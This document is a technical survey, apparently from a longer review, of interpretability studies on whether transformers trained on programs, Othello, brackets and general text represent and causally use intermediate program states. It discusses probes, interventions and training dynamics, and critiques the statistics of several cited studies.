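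*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report on the same model, describes how the model computes the board state. Under one rule, if a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts its record of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". This shift is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it.

The model also seems to use many local rules to find legal moves. The game has 1,036 patterns of discs in a line that make a particular move legal. Individual neurons in three of the model's layers detected 75.2 percent of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 percent on average and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. The researchers' best guess was that the model is just a collection of independent heuristics, but they could not rule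 out that it had also learned one compact algorithm.

Some readers replied that a parallel algorithm would also look like a mass of local checks. A game can last 60 moves and the model has only eight layers, so it cannot update the board one move at a time. A model can also piece the board together from hundreds of narrow heuristics and still use the result, and the edits test only that use. The Othello evidence is therefore much stronger for the claim that a model uses its states than for the claim that one general mechanism produces them.

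Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the probing experiments with seven language models, including Flan-T5, which had already been instruction-tuned. They recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy. This makes it less likely that decodable board states are specific to one network, but it adds no evidence about whether the models use them.

### Following a value through a chain of assignments

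Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, applied interchange interventions to a model that executes programs. Each program has 16 assignments and a final line that asks for the value of one variable. A shortened example has four lines:

```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, and reaching it from `z` takes three hops, through `q` and `b`. The full programs need one to four hops, in equal proportions. The remaining lines form other chains, some of which branch off from the correct one. Wu and colleagues made many of these distractor chains long, because in early experiments models had learned to pick the number at the end of the longest chain.

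The model is a transformer with 37.8 million parameters, 12 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Each layer has eight attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from one token position to another. Training started from random parameters and used only next-token prediction on 450,000 programs, each followed by its answer. The model received no other text and no post-training. As in the Karel experiment, the training text contained final results but not the intermediate steps.

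The model went through three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit and got about 12 percent of programs right, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. In the second phase, accuracy jumped to 56 percent, and the model usually answered with the number on the first line and sometimes with the one on the second. The first line always assigns a number, because there is no earlier variable to copy, and long chains tend to start there. This shortcut solved over 90 percent of the programs whose answer was on line 1.

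The model stayed at this level for thousands of steps before its accuracy rose from 56 to 99 percent, and it finished above 99.9 percent. Five more training runs with different random parameters went through the same phases. In another run, Wu and colleagues left out a tenth of the combinations of variable and number. That model did about as well on the test programs, which included the missing combinations, so it had not simply memorized pairs such as `b` and 8.

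For the interventions, they made a counterfactual copy of each program that differed only in the root, the number at the start of the chain. In the example, `b = 8` might become `b = 3`. They then copied one vector at a time from the counterfactual run into the original run and checked whether the answer changed from 8 to 3. Repeating this for each layer and token showed where the value was at each stage. They also copied the outputs of individual heads to find which ones moved the value.

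Suppose the four lines of the example are scattered through a full-length program, with `b = 8` below the second line so that the early shortcuts do not apply. The table shows the approximate route of the value. Head 6.5 means head 5 in layer 6.

| Token that holds the value | Layers | Heads that bring it there |
|---|---|---|
| `8` in `b = 8` | up to about 6 | none, since the number is in the text |
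| `b` in `q = b` | about 7 to 8 | 6.5 and, to a lesser extent, 7.7 |
| `q` in `z = q` | about 8 to 9 | mainly 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| `z` in `#z:` | about 10 | mainly 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| the final colon | after 11 | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Replacing the vector at `b` in `q = b` around layer 8 should therefore change the answer to 3. Replacing the vector at the original `8` in layer 10 should have no effect, because the model has already moved the value to a later token.

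To copy the right value, a head has to attend to the right line. Wu and colleagues found that, in the vectors on the right-hand side of assignments, ten directions encode the number and 26 encode the name of the variable that the line assigns. Swapping only one of these groups between two programs had the predicted effect 92 percent of the time for numbers and 87 percent for names. The name thus works like a memory address, and the number like the content stored there. In `q = b`, a head can attend to the earlier position with the address `b` and copy its content, 8, into the residual stream at the current position.

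Unlike the Karel study, Wu and colleagues' work shows that the model uses an intermediate value to produce its answer. It also identifies which parts of the network move that value. Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third hops, which suggests that the model reuses one mechanism instead of learning a separate one for each step.

However, the map of the circuit is incomplete. In four-hop programs, replacing any single vector after the second assignment in the chain no longer reliably changes the answer. The value may be spread over several positions by then.

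The finished model still uses an early shortcut alongside the general mechanism. When the answer is on line 1 and more than one hop away, the model sends the number almost directly to the final colon in the first layers, without following the chain. The corresponding interventions succeeded more than 80 percent of the time throughout training. The shortcut for line 2 was active only early in training. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model built its general mechanism on top of the line 1 shortcut and overrides that shortcut when it would give the wrong answer.

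The surviving shortcut makes the model less reliable on programs of unfamiliar length. Wu and colleagues tested programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy remained high when the answer was on line 2 or later, but dropped sharply when it was on line 1 and the program was shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The model can therefore follow assignments correctly in one program and fail on an equally simple one.

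The model also remained accurate on chains of up to 13 hops, as long as the answer was not in the first lines. The route in the table cannot explain this, because moving a value one hop per layer would take at least 13 layers and the model has 12. The model might shorten a long chain by resolving several of its lines at once. The test may also be easier than it appears. If the programs had the usual 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain would leave only three others, so the model would have at most four numbers to choose from.

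Linear probes alone, however, would suggest that the same model does not track program states at all. Wu and colleagues trained probes to read the values of all 26 variables from the vector at the end of each line. Even at the best layer, the probes recovered the complete program state only 8.9 percent of the time and the values of assigned variables 30.9 percent of the time.

Each line's vector may store the value of its own variable, so that the program state is spread over many positions and no single vector contains all of it. This explanation is more likely than the one Wu and colleagues suggest, that the model tracks only the assignments relevant to the question. The question comes last, and in this kind of transformer a vector cannot depend on later text, so the model cannot select the relevant chain while processing the assignments. A probe that reads one position, as the Karel probes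 do, would miss a state spread over many positions.

The programs in this experiment only copy values, with no arithmetic and no commands, such as `move`, whose effect depends on the current state. The results therefore show that next-token prediction can produce a working mechanism for one rule of a formal semantics, the assignment of one variable's value to another.

### Information that a bracket model can do without

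In Wu and colleagues' model, interventions succeeded where probes failed. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found that probes could read information that the model did not need. Their models were small transformers, with two layers and one head per layer, trained only to predict the next token in strings of balanced brackets.

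In a string such as `([{}])`, every closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. An opening bracket in effect puts an item on a stack, and a closing bracket removes the top one. Sharma and colleagues looked for three properties of this stack: its depth after each bracket (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example), the distance between brackets in the nested structure, and the position of the top item. They could decode all three early in training.

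Only one of the internal signals that Sharma and colleagues tested was essential for choosing the right closing bracket. At each closing bracket, the second layer's head directs at least 98 percent of its attention to the matching opening bracket. When they blocked this connection in models trained on harder versions of the task, accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart fell by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection. A probe's estimates of nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the directions the probe used did not reduce accuracy. Removing a few directions for distance also had almost no effect, while removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy substantially.

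In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues intervened on the calculation that determines where the head attends, and found that depth and distance both play a part in it. The models can still work without the directions that the probe found, possibly because the same information is available in another form.

An intervention also has to be tested on a decision that depends on the edited feature. A model needs only the top of the stack to choose the right type of closing bracket, but it needs the stack's depth to predict whether another bracket can open, because the strings have a maximum depth. Removing depth might have done more damage to those predictions, which the accuracy score leaves out. Similarly, editing the encoded position in Karel might not change the next command if the robot only has to turn.

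Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simple English task in which a verb has to agree with its subject despite other nouns in between. Blocking the connection from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. They caution that both tasks depend on finding a single earlier token, which may favor this kind of mechanism, and that tasks that require combining several properties could give a different result.

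### Pretrained models and changing states

Larger models trained on general text seem not to update a complete state when the task doesn't require it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses patching to study how models answer questions about the contents of boxes after a series of changes. The results suggest that the models gather the relevant information when a question requires it, rather than updating a full record after every change. One explanation the paper considers is that pretraining does little to make a model learn information that is not directly relevant to the task. Karel differs because the best next command depends on the current state at every step.

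*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) finds something similar for swaps in Gemma and Llama models. When two people exchange objects, the models keep the original record of who had what. When asked about one person, they use the swap to redirect the search to the other person's original object. The details differ between the two model families.

In the three-line program that swaps `x` and `y`, this strategy would leave 3 and −7 where the model first stored them and change only which one it fetches for `x`. The final answer would be right, but a probe that looked for the new value of `x` right after the swap might not find it. Under the trace definition of meaning, such a model would have the correct input-output behavior without an explicit copy of each intermediate state. Whether it represents those states depends on whether a record of the original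 state, plus instructions for reading it, counts as a representation of the updated state.

The evidence is weaker for real code. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) tests whether Gemma 2 2B uses information about a variable's role, such as counting the passes through a loop, when it writes Python programs. Removing features associated with a role changed the code in ways that suggest the model uses them. But the effects were not very specific to that role, and many more programs failed their tests. Strengthening the features gave only weak evidence that they are enough to produce the role. A role is also much coarser than a program state, since a loop counter keeps the same role while its value changes on every pass.

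## How the representations develop during training

If the Karel model relies on internal program states to write correct programs, those states should become readable around when its programs start to work. Jin and Rinard could check this because they probed a snapshot of the model every 4,000 batches, or roughly every 5 percent of training.

### Three phases of the Karel run

They also tracked perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of five means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The run fell into three phases:

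| Share of training | Programs the model wrote | Perplexity on reference programs | Generative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | highly repetitive | flat from about 20% | about 10% |
| 50–75% | increasingly varied | falling | 10% to 25% |
| 75–100% | variety roughly constant | falling at the same rate | 25% to over 90% |

Jin and Rinard call these phases babbling, syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition. About a fifth of the way through training, the model wrote nine `pickMarker` commands for every specification. The robot's arrow hides any markers on its square, so this program leaves every grid looking the same. It therefore satisfies any specification whose reference program also has no visible effect, such as `putMarker` alone or `turnLeft` followed by `turnRight`. If all program lengths and commands were equally likely in the test set, about 12 percent of specifications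 would have such a reference program. Under that assumption, the test set should have about 6,470 different reference programs, and it has 6,473. A model can therefore reach an accuracy of roughly 10 percent by writing only programs that have no visible effect.

The name "syntax acquisition" is a little misleading. The software allowed the model to choose only program tokens, and any list of the five commands is a well-formed program, so the model had no grammar to learn. The order of the commands in the training programs was also random, so the model could predict which command came next better than chance only by using the grids. Under greedy decoding, a model that ignored the grids would write the same program for every specification. When the model began to write varied programs, it must have started to use the grids. It had therefore begun to learn how grids relate to commands before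 the phase that Jin and Rinard identify with semantics.

### High probe scores from a trivial program

The probes scored well in the first half of training, although the model could hardly write a correct program. A robot that only picks up markers never moves or turns, so its position relative to the start is always zero, and a probe can get this feature right every time without reading the hidden state. The robot's heading and whether there is an obstacle ahead also keep their starting values, which the probe can learn to find without learning how commands change them. The task became harder as the model's programs became more varied, and all three probes reached their lowest scores in the middle phase.

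The flip control removes the early peak. Flip exchanges left and right turns but leaves `pickMarker` unchanged, so a program of nine `pickMarker` commands produces the same states under the original and flipped semantics. The two probes then learn from identical labels, so any gap between them is training noise. This corrects the inflated score, but the gap would also be zero if the model represented the robot's state perfectly.

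The comparison is more informative once the model's programs contain turns. Jin and Rinard found that the flip gap stayed around zero in the middle phase and became positive around the start of the last phase. This happened for states at every depth in the program, including those after one to five commands, which never appeared in the training text.

### What the regressions can show

Jin and Rinard fitted a straight line relating semantic content to generative accuracy over the second half of training. The $R^2$, the share of the variation in one quantity explained by its linear relationship with the other, was 0.904 for the linear probe, 0.886 for the one-layer MLP and 0.821 for the two-layer MLP, with p-values below 0.001.

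These are high values from very few data points. For a regression with one predictor and $n$ observations, the p-value comes from

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 (n-2)}{1 - R^2}}.$$

One of the weaker results in the same analysis has an $R^2$ of 0.555 and a p-value of 0.021, which is consistent with a sample of nine snapshots ($n = 9$). The snapshot schedule also implies about nine in the second half of the run.

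Any two quantities that rise over nine snapshots tend to have a high $R^2$. For example, the numbers from 1 to 9 and their squares have an $R^2$ of 0.95. The p-values are also valid only if the observations are independent, but each snapshot is the previous one after another 4,000 batches of training. A stricter analysis would test whether the intervals with the largest gains in semantic content also had the largest gains in accuracy. It would still cover only one training run, and a correlation could not show that the representations caused the improvement.

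The alternative semantics show how little the raw correlations establish. The table gives the $R^2$ with generative accuracy for each probe's score on current states, and for the gap between original and flip:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.904 | 0.527 | 0.869 |
| One-layer MLP | 0.886 | 0.903 | 0.614 |
| Two-layer MLP | 0.821 | 0.843 | 0.630 |

For both MLPs, the score under the wrong semantics followed accuracy slightly more closely than the score under the real semantics did. The gap between the two scores is better evidence because it removes whatever made both sets of states easier to read, but the objection about shared trends applies to it too.

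The model also wrote different programs at each snapshot, so the probes' scores are not directly comparable across snapshots. The experiment with blank outputs avoids this problem because it used the same reference programs throughout. The score for the state one step back still rose with generative accuracy, with $R^2$ values of 0.838, 0.817 and 0.701 for the three probes. The probes' improvement is therefore not just a result of the model writing programs that are easier to probe.

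### Correct programs that differ from the training text

As the model's programs became more accurate, they became shorter on average than the reference programs. Throughout training, the model's perplexity was lower on its own programs than on the reference programs, by a roughly constant margin. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model underfits the program tokens in its training text, meaning it matches their distribution less closely than it could. They argue that its growing accuracy can't come entirely from imitating that distribution.

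The conclusion is right, but these observations only weakly support it. Greedy decoding lowers the perplexity of the model's own programs, and even a perfect model would spread its probability over all the programs that fit the specification, not just the reference. A perfect model would also give shorter programs higher probability. With five commands and equally common lengths, any particular six-command program is 625 times as likely to appear in the training text as any particular ten-command program, so if both fit a specification, the shorter one is much more likely to be the reference. This preference could explain much of the shortening, although greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable program. Jin and Rinard accept that greedy decoding is part of the reason.

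If the model had learned only the distribution of program text, it could not have fit its programs to the specifications, and it would have stayed near the 12 percent that programs with no visible effect achieve. To reach 92.4 percent, it had to learn how commands relate to changes in the grids.

### Whether this was a phase transition

In the last quarter of training, generative accuracy climbed quickly, from 25 percent to over 90 percent, while the probe scores rose steadily. That quarter lasted 19,000 batches and contained only about five snapshots. Jin and Rinard write that the probe's ability to read intermediate states "undergoes a phase transition during training", though in physics that term means an abrupt change.

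Counting a program as correct only when every command is right can also make gradual learning look sudden. If a specification requires eight particular commands, a model that gets each one right 84 percent of the time, with independent errors, writes the whole program correctly 25 percent of the time. At 99 percent per command, it succeeds 92 percent of the time. Perplexity on the reference programs, which is not an all-or-nothing measure, kept falling in the last phase at the same rate as before.

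*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) compared the log-probability of correct answers with accuracy on eight tasks, such as sorting, addition and reversing a list. Billa trained six small transformers (405,000 to 151 million parameters) from scratch to predict the tokens of the answers, with no post-training. The log-probability of the correct answer got halfway to its final value 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50 percent. At that halfway point, the models typically got 0 to 15 percent of answers right. Billa still uses accuracy to decide when a model has acquired a skill, because a model that is almost always wrong can't perform the task. But a sharp rise in accuracy does not imply a sharp change inside the model.

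Some of the timing may also depend on Jin and Rinard's learning-rate schedule. The rate had fallen to about 30 percent of its peak when the last phase began and to 5 percent when training ended. "Phase transition" is therefore a fair informal name for the rise in accuracy in this run, but a phase transition in the representations has not been established. Showing one would require more frequent snapshots, scores for individual commands and several training runs. The evidence for distinct stages is stronger for Wu and colleagues' variable-binding model, whose phases recurred in five more runs.

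### Checkpoints of larger models

With the Pythia models, researchers can follow much larger networks through training. The research group EleutherAI trained them on a large collection of general text by next-token prediction alone and released checkpoints, copies of each model saved during training. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used these checkpoints in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* to study in-context binding, the ability to keep track of which items in a prompt belong together.

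Each prompt lists pairs such as "lock: balance" and "mutex: queue", followed by distracting text and a question about which word belongs with one of the names. With six pairs, a random guess among the listed words is right 16.7 percent of the time. This tests recall, and the model doesn't have to execute anything, because the answer is in the prompt and nothing changes it before the question. The task is closer to looking up a variable after a single assignment than to working out where a Karel robot is after six commands.

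In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, probe accuracy rose from 0.261 at the first checkpoint to 0.972 at the last, while the model's own accuracy reached only 0.610. The gap grew by 0.179 for every tenfold increase in training steps. The 410-million-parameter model showed no clear trend.

These figures come from a second implementation of the experiment, which probed a single layer chosen in advance. The main sweep always probed a middle layer, and its final scores were lower. The table gives the rank correlation between probe accuracy and training step, which is 1 if accuracy rises at every checkpoint. It also includes pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

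| Model | Checkpoints | Rank correlation | Final probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 9 | −0.24 | close to guessing |
| Pythia-410M | 10 | 0.47 (not significant) | close to guessing |
| Pythia-1B | 14 | 0.89 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 7 | 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 7 | 0.96 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 14 | 0.85 | 2.33 times guessing |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6 | 0.03 (not significant) | 1.20 times guessing |
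| OLMo-2-13B | 17 | 0.68 | 1.58 times guessing |

The preprint's release doesn't include the code that produced the OLMo-2 probe scores, so nobody outside the project can tell how the researchers chose the layers or built the prompts. Several of the newer analyses also depend on files that are not yet public, and Ravulapalli and Chadha say these gaps limit independent reproduction. They excluded Pythia-2.8B because some of its checkpoints had duplicate weights. The Pythia trend is more credible than the OLMo-2 results, which are only suggestive, because it appears at three model sizes and in two implementations.

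The probe has an advantage over the model because it is trained to use the hidden state for this particular question, while the model's answer is just the word with the highest score. The difference between 0.972 and 0.610 therefore doesn't establish that the model had the right answer and failed to express it. To test for this, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one classifier on the last hidden state and another on the scores the model gave to the 25 possible answers. Among prompts that the final checkpoint got wrong, they detected no advantage for the hidden state, so there was no sign that information was lost between the hidden state and the scores.

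Both classifiers also did badly in that test, which used prompts worded differently from those in training. They identified the right word in only 14 and 18 percent of the model's errors, about as often as guessing among the six listed words. In the second implementation, the probe had been right on 95.3 percent of the model's errors. The two tests used different layers and different amounts of training data, so they are not directly comparable, but they show how much a probe score can depend on the set-up.

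### Whether representation comes before behavior

The Pythia results don't establish that the model learns to represent program states before it learns to use them. A probe that could read the states well before the model wrote correct programs would suggest that order. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that probe accuracy improved faster than the model's own accuracy and ended higher, but they found no difference distinguishable from zero between the times when the two began to rise. They could not say when probe accuracy began to rise because it was already above the guessing rate at the first checkpoint.

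They also edited hidden states in cases where a checkpoint had answered wrongly. At step 8,000 of Pythia-1.4B's training, pushing the hidden state toward the correct answer fixed 239 of 298 errors, while pushing it toward the probe's answer fixed only 56. At the last checkpoint, step 143,000, the two edits fixed 241 and 174 of 271 errors. So at step 8,000 the later layers could usually use the correct signal, but the probe often failed to provide it. This model may have developed the ability to use an encoded answer before the answer was easy to read from its hidden states. In Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, both edits became much more effective between the same two checkpoints.

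Billa reports the opposite order, in which information appears in the hidden states before the models can use it. At the last checkpoint before a model passed 50 percent accuracy on a task, linear probes usually predicted the right output token much more often than the model answered correctly. For example, the 7.4-million-parameter model never reversed a five-token list correctly at that point, but a probe on its last layer identified 70 percent of the tokens.

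The comparison is uneven because the probe is scored on each token and the model only on complete answers. When the smallest model added two-digit numbers, it got 43 percent of sums right, and the probe got 75 percent of tokens right. If errors were independent, getting 75 percent of digits right would mean getting 42 percent of three-digit sums right, so the model may have been as accurate as the probe. Some probes also scored well before the model was trained. When a task has only three possible answers, as in comparing two numbers, a probe can learn much of it from the input alone.

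Billa also found that the number of dimensions the hidden states effectively occupy dropped sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 training steps and then recovered. The models learned the harder tasks only after this recovery. In Pythia-2.8B, the drop and recovery came about 49,000 steps before the model could do a logical ordering task. But the drop occurred at about the same time for every task, so it would precede any skill that took longer to learn. Among tasks of similar difficulty, the size of the drop did not predict which one a model would learn first.

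*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) shows most clearly why an untrained baseline is needed. Ravulapalli and Chadha cite an earlier version, subtitled "when learned representations outrun behavior", as evidence that internal structure can mature before behavior does. The later version drops the subtitle and shows that part of the apparent structure is present without training.

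The transformers in that study receive the digits of a whole number $n$ and write the digits of $n/2$ if $n$ is even or $3n+1$ if it is odd. An encoder processes the input, and a separate decoder writes the answer. Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained them from random parameters on this task alone. One base-8 model learned from 1,000 numbers and began to succeed on new ones only around step 44,000. Long before then, a linear probe could perfectly read the remainder of $n$ divided by 16 from the model's encoder. The probe could also do this with an encoder that had random parameters, because the last two digits in base 8 determine the remainder.

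The first digit of the answer is a better test because it depends on several input digits. A probe predicted it correctly 85.2 percent of the time from the random encoder, 93.9 percent from the trained encoder at step 2,000, and 99.5 percent at step 160,000. Some of the relevant structure therefore formed before the model could do the task, but the early gain from training was only 8.7 percentage points.

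Gomezjurado Gonzalez also measured how useful the encoder was to a new decoder. She froze the encoder at different points in its training, attached an untrained decoder and trained the decoder for 1,000 steps on the same small number of examples. Its accuracy was 30.3 percent with the encoder from step 2,000, 59.6 percent with the one from step 50,000 and 92.9 percent with the one from step 200,000. Most of this improvement came after the original model had learned the task, whereas by the probe's measure the representation had formed partly before then. The frozen-encoder comparison used only one training run, but it suggests that whether representation comes before behavior depends on what counts as having a representation.

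Ravulapalli and Chadha also followed a model through training on code, but this was post-training, not next-token prediction. The model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, received rewards for its solutions to coding problems. Over 2,400 training steps, its accuracy on the binding task with ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while new probes trained at each checkpoint showed no clear trend. Output can therefore get worse without a detectable change in what a probe can read. However, the task again tested recall, and the preprint's probes of values in executed code gave much less clear results.

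The Karel measurements do not support the idea that the representations developed first. Jin and Rinard describe them as emerging "in lockstep" with the ability to write correct programs. In the middle phase, generative accuracy rose from 10 to 25 percent while the flip gap stayed around zero. Taken at face value, this would mean that behavior began to improve before any state could be attributed to the model using the flip control. But that control can miss a real representation, and the snapshots were 4,000 batches apart, too far to reveal a short delay in either direction.

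An experiment could address the question more directly by changing the representations and measuring the effect on learning. Howe (2026) does this in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* by building different kinds of structure into the representations of a one-layer transformer that learns modular addition. For Karel, a researcher could train one model whose hidden states encode the robot's real heading from the start and another whose hidden states encode the flipped heading. If the model with the real heading learned to write correct programs sooner, that would be evidence that the representation helps produce the behavior.

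## What pretrained code models and coding agents encode about programs

In the Karel and variable-binding experiments, the researchers generated every training example, so they knew what the text contained. Nobody has that control over public code, which appears alongside documentation, unit tests and example output. If a model trained on this data represents program states, it may have learned them from the programs or from these records of execution. Many code models also receive post-training that rewards working code, which is another possible source.

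### Properties that do not require execution

Early probing studies of code models looked mainly for static properties, which a reader can determine without running the program. Two examples are the syntax tree, which shows how the parts of a program nest, and data flow, which links each use of a variable to the assignments that could have supplied its value.

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, summarize earlier research on what code models encode. Karmakar and Robbes (2021, 2023) reported that code models captured properties such as valid types more readily than structural ones such as cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program. Troshin and Chirkova (2022) tested syntax, data flow and several semantic properties. The models they tested encoded syntactic structure and variable names well but captured little about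 whether two programs compute the same thing, as `x := x + x` and `x := 2 * x` do. Much of this early work used BERT-style models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, so it provides little evidence about next-token prediction.

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2026) studied two decoder-only models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on code in five languages, using the base versions, which had no post-training. The lower layers mainly encoded the syntax of individual languages. Hidden states in the middle layers changed least when the wording and syntax of the code changed, and fine syntactic detail was hardest to read there. Yin and colleagues call the middle layers "concept layers" and conclude that they encode meaning shared across languages.

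That is more than surface form, but it is still a static property. A sorting function in Python and one in Java may produce similar hidden states because they share variable names and a familiar structure. The model can produce these similar states without encoding what either function does to the list `[3, 1, 2]`. Testing whether it encodes this requires programs with particular inputs and labels that come from running them.

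### Guessing a value and computing it

Ravulapalli and Chadha obtained such labels by running the reference solutions to two sets of Python exercises, MBPP and HumanEval, and recording the final value of a variable in each solution. They then probed four code models, whose own answers were correct for 70 to 75 percent of these values. They mainly wanted to know whether a probe could find the right value when the model's answer was wrong.

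The result depends on what counts as guessing. In this program, every value is a single digit:

```
a = 2
b = 5
c = 8
a = b
```

The final value of `a` is 5. A random guess among all ten digits is right 10 percent of the time (the vocabulary baseline). Only three digits appear in the program, so a random guess among those is right 33 percent of the time (the present-set baseline). A probe that detected which digits were in the text and picked one at random would be more than three times as accurate as the vocabulary baseline without tracking any assignments.

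Ravulapalli and Chadha's baselines were close to those in the example, at 10 percent for the vocabulary and about 31 percent for values present in the prompt. They set a passing threshold of twice the vocabulary baseline before running the test. Probes on three of the four models passed, scoring 2.8 to 3.7 times that baseline. Against the second baseline, however, the scores were only 0.9 to 1.2 times chance, and all four confidence intervals included chance. The probes predicted the executed value more often than the most recent one (25 percent versus 12 percent), so they were not simply repeating the last number in the text. But their accuracy gives no good reason to think that they read a computed value.

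An attempt to edit the values was also inconclusive. In the model with the clearest results, pushing the hidden state toward the value that the probe had read corrected 49 percent of errors, but pushing it toward wrong content still corrected 33 percent. In 18 earlier runs on synthetic prompts, wrong content had always made the model's answers worse. Since wrong content can also fix errors, a successful correction is weak evidence that the model uses the value.

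The same preprint reports another test, in which six models had to track one variable through a Python program and give a value that did not appear in the prompt. When a model answered wrongly, the probe found the right value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as the present-set baseline did. This is much better evidence that the hidden states contain the result of following a program.

The probe never did better than the model's own logits, the scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens. In 29 to 41 percent of cases, the value that the probe recovered was the model's second choice. The scores can therefore contain the right answer even when the model outputs a wrong one. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a model that chooses between two answers. It always gives the first a score of 0, and it gives the second −1 when the second is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always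 outputs the first answer, but you can tell from the second score which answer is right. Similarly, the value that the tracked-variable probe recovered was already in the model's output scores, though it wasn't the highest-scoring one.

Two further tests show how easily a probe can read information stated in the prompt instead of results that must be worked out from it. When the task was to track the contents of boxes, a probe read the contents stated at the start with 54 to 87 percent accuracy, but the contents after the changes with only 0 to 29 percent. On CRUXEval problems, which ask for a function's output, probes read the given input at 12.7 to 16 times chance and the output at 2.7 to 5.1 times chance. The output test included only 7 to 12 model errors, far below the planned minimum of 40, so it cannot rule out that the model represents a computed state.

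None of these results can be attributed specifically to next-token prediction. Ravulapalli and Chadha identify only one of the code models in these tests, and only as "deepseek", so it is unclear which models had post-training.

### When an answer becomes usable

*From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is clearer about training. The researchers studied 16 models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using the original pretrained weights without instruction tuning. They examined how an answer develops from layer to layer. A probe may be able to read the answer in an early layer even when the rest of the model cannot yet turn it into output.

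Chen and colleagues generated 24,300 short Python programs, 4,050 in each of six groups. Every program ends with a comment such as `# The value of result is "`, and the next token should be a single digit. They took the hidden state at each program's last token after every layer and tested it in two ways.

The first test checks whether the answer is available at a layer, meaning that a linear probe can read it there. The probe chooses among the ten digits and an eleventh option for states that do not indicate any single digit. Chen and colleagues trained the eleventh option on similar programs whose answers had more than one digit.

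The other test is for readiness, which means that the model's own remaining layers can produce the answer without access to the program. Chen and colleagues call the method context-stripped decoding:

1. Run the model on the program and the question, and save the final-position vector $h^\ell$ after layer $\ell$.
2. Run the model on the question alone. After layer $\ell$, replace its final-position vector with $h^\ell$.
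3. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the scores of the digits.

The question alone makes some digits more likely than others, and it strongly favors 1. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the scores $z_{\text{base}}$ that the model gives when nothing has been replaced:

$$z^\ell = z^\ell_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{base}}.$$

Suppose the program returns 7. If 7 has the highest corrected score, the saved vector contained enough information for the later layers to produce it, since they could no longer access the code. Those layers may still have done part of the calculation, so the vector need not have contained the finished answer.

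Chen and colleagues define "brewing" as the interval from the first layer where the probe is right to the first layer where both tests are right. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, this interval averaged 10.7 layers, or about 38 percent of the network. The averages for the 16 models were between 24 and 42 percent.

The definition makes this process look more orderly than it is. $R$ requires the probe to be right as well, so the interval can never be negative, even when context-stripped decoding succeeds first. The probe was right no later than context-stripped decoding in 74.2 percent of cases, so in up to about a quarter of cases the order was reversed or one of the tests never succeeded.

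The estimate of when the answer becomes available may also be too early. On average, the probe was first right between 10 and 19 percent of the way through the network, around layers 3 to 5 in a 28-layer model. A probe guessing at random among ten digits, independently at each of five layers, would be right at least once 41 percent of the time. When Chen and colleagues required two or three correct layers in a row, the average interval stayed at around ten layers, so isolated lucky guesses do not explain it. However, neighboring layers have similar hidden states, so a lucky guess at one layer is likely to be right at the next too.

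A bigger concern is that the probes may rely on surface cues. They succeeded earliest on value-tracking programs, in which a value passes unchanged through functions or containers. The answer is already in the text of these programs, and Chen and colleagues did not compare their probes with a present-set baseline. They also did not balance the answers, so a probe could score higher by favoring common digits. Part of the interval may therefore measure how long the model takes to select a digit it has read, without calculating anything.

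Readiness is therefore the better measure, and measuring it in other ways gave similar results. When Chen and colleagues kept the full prompt but blocked the question from attending to the code after a given layer, accuracy by layer had a correlation of 0.98 with the original results. Three differently worded questions gave an average correlation of 0.97.

### Four ways a program can turn out

Chen and colleagues sort the programs for which an answer became available into four outcomes. A program is resolved if its answer becomes ready and the model outputs it, and overprocessed if the answer becomes ready but the model outputs something else. If the answer never becomes ready, the program is misresolved when context-stripped decoding settles on a wrong digit in the last quarter of the layers, and unresolved when it settles on no digit there. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B,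 leaving out the 0.1 to 5.9 percent of programs whose answer the probe never found.

| Program type | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value tracking | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Arithmetic | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |
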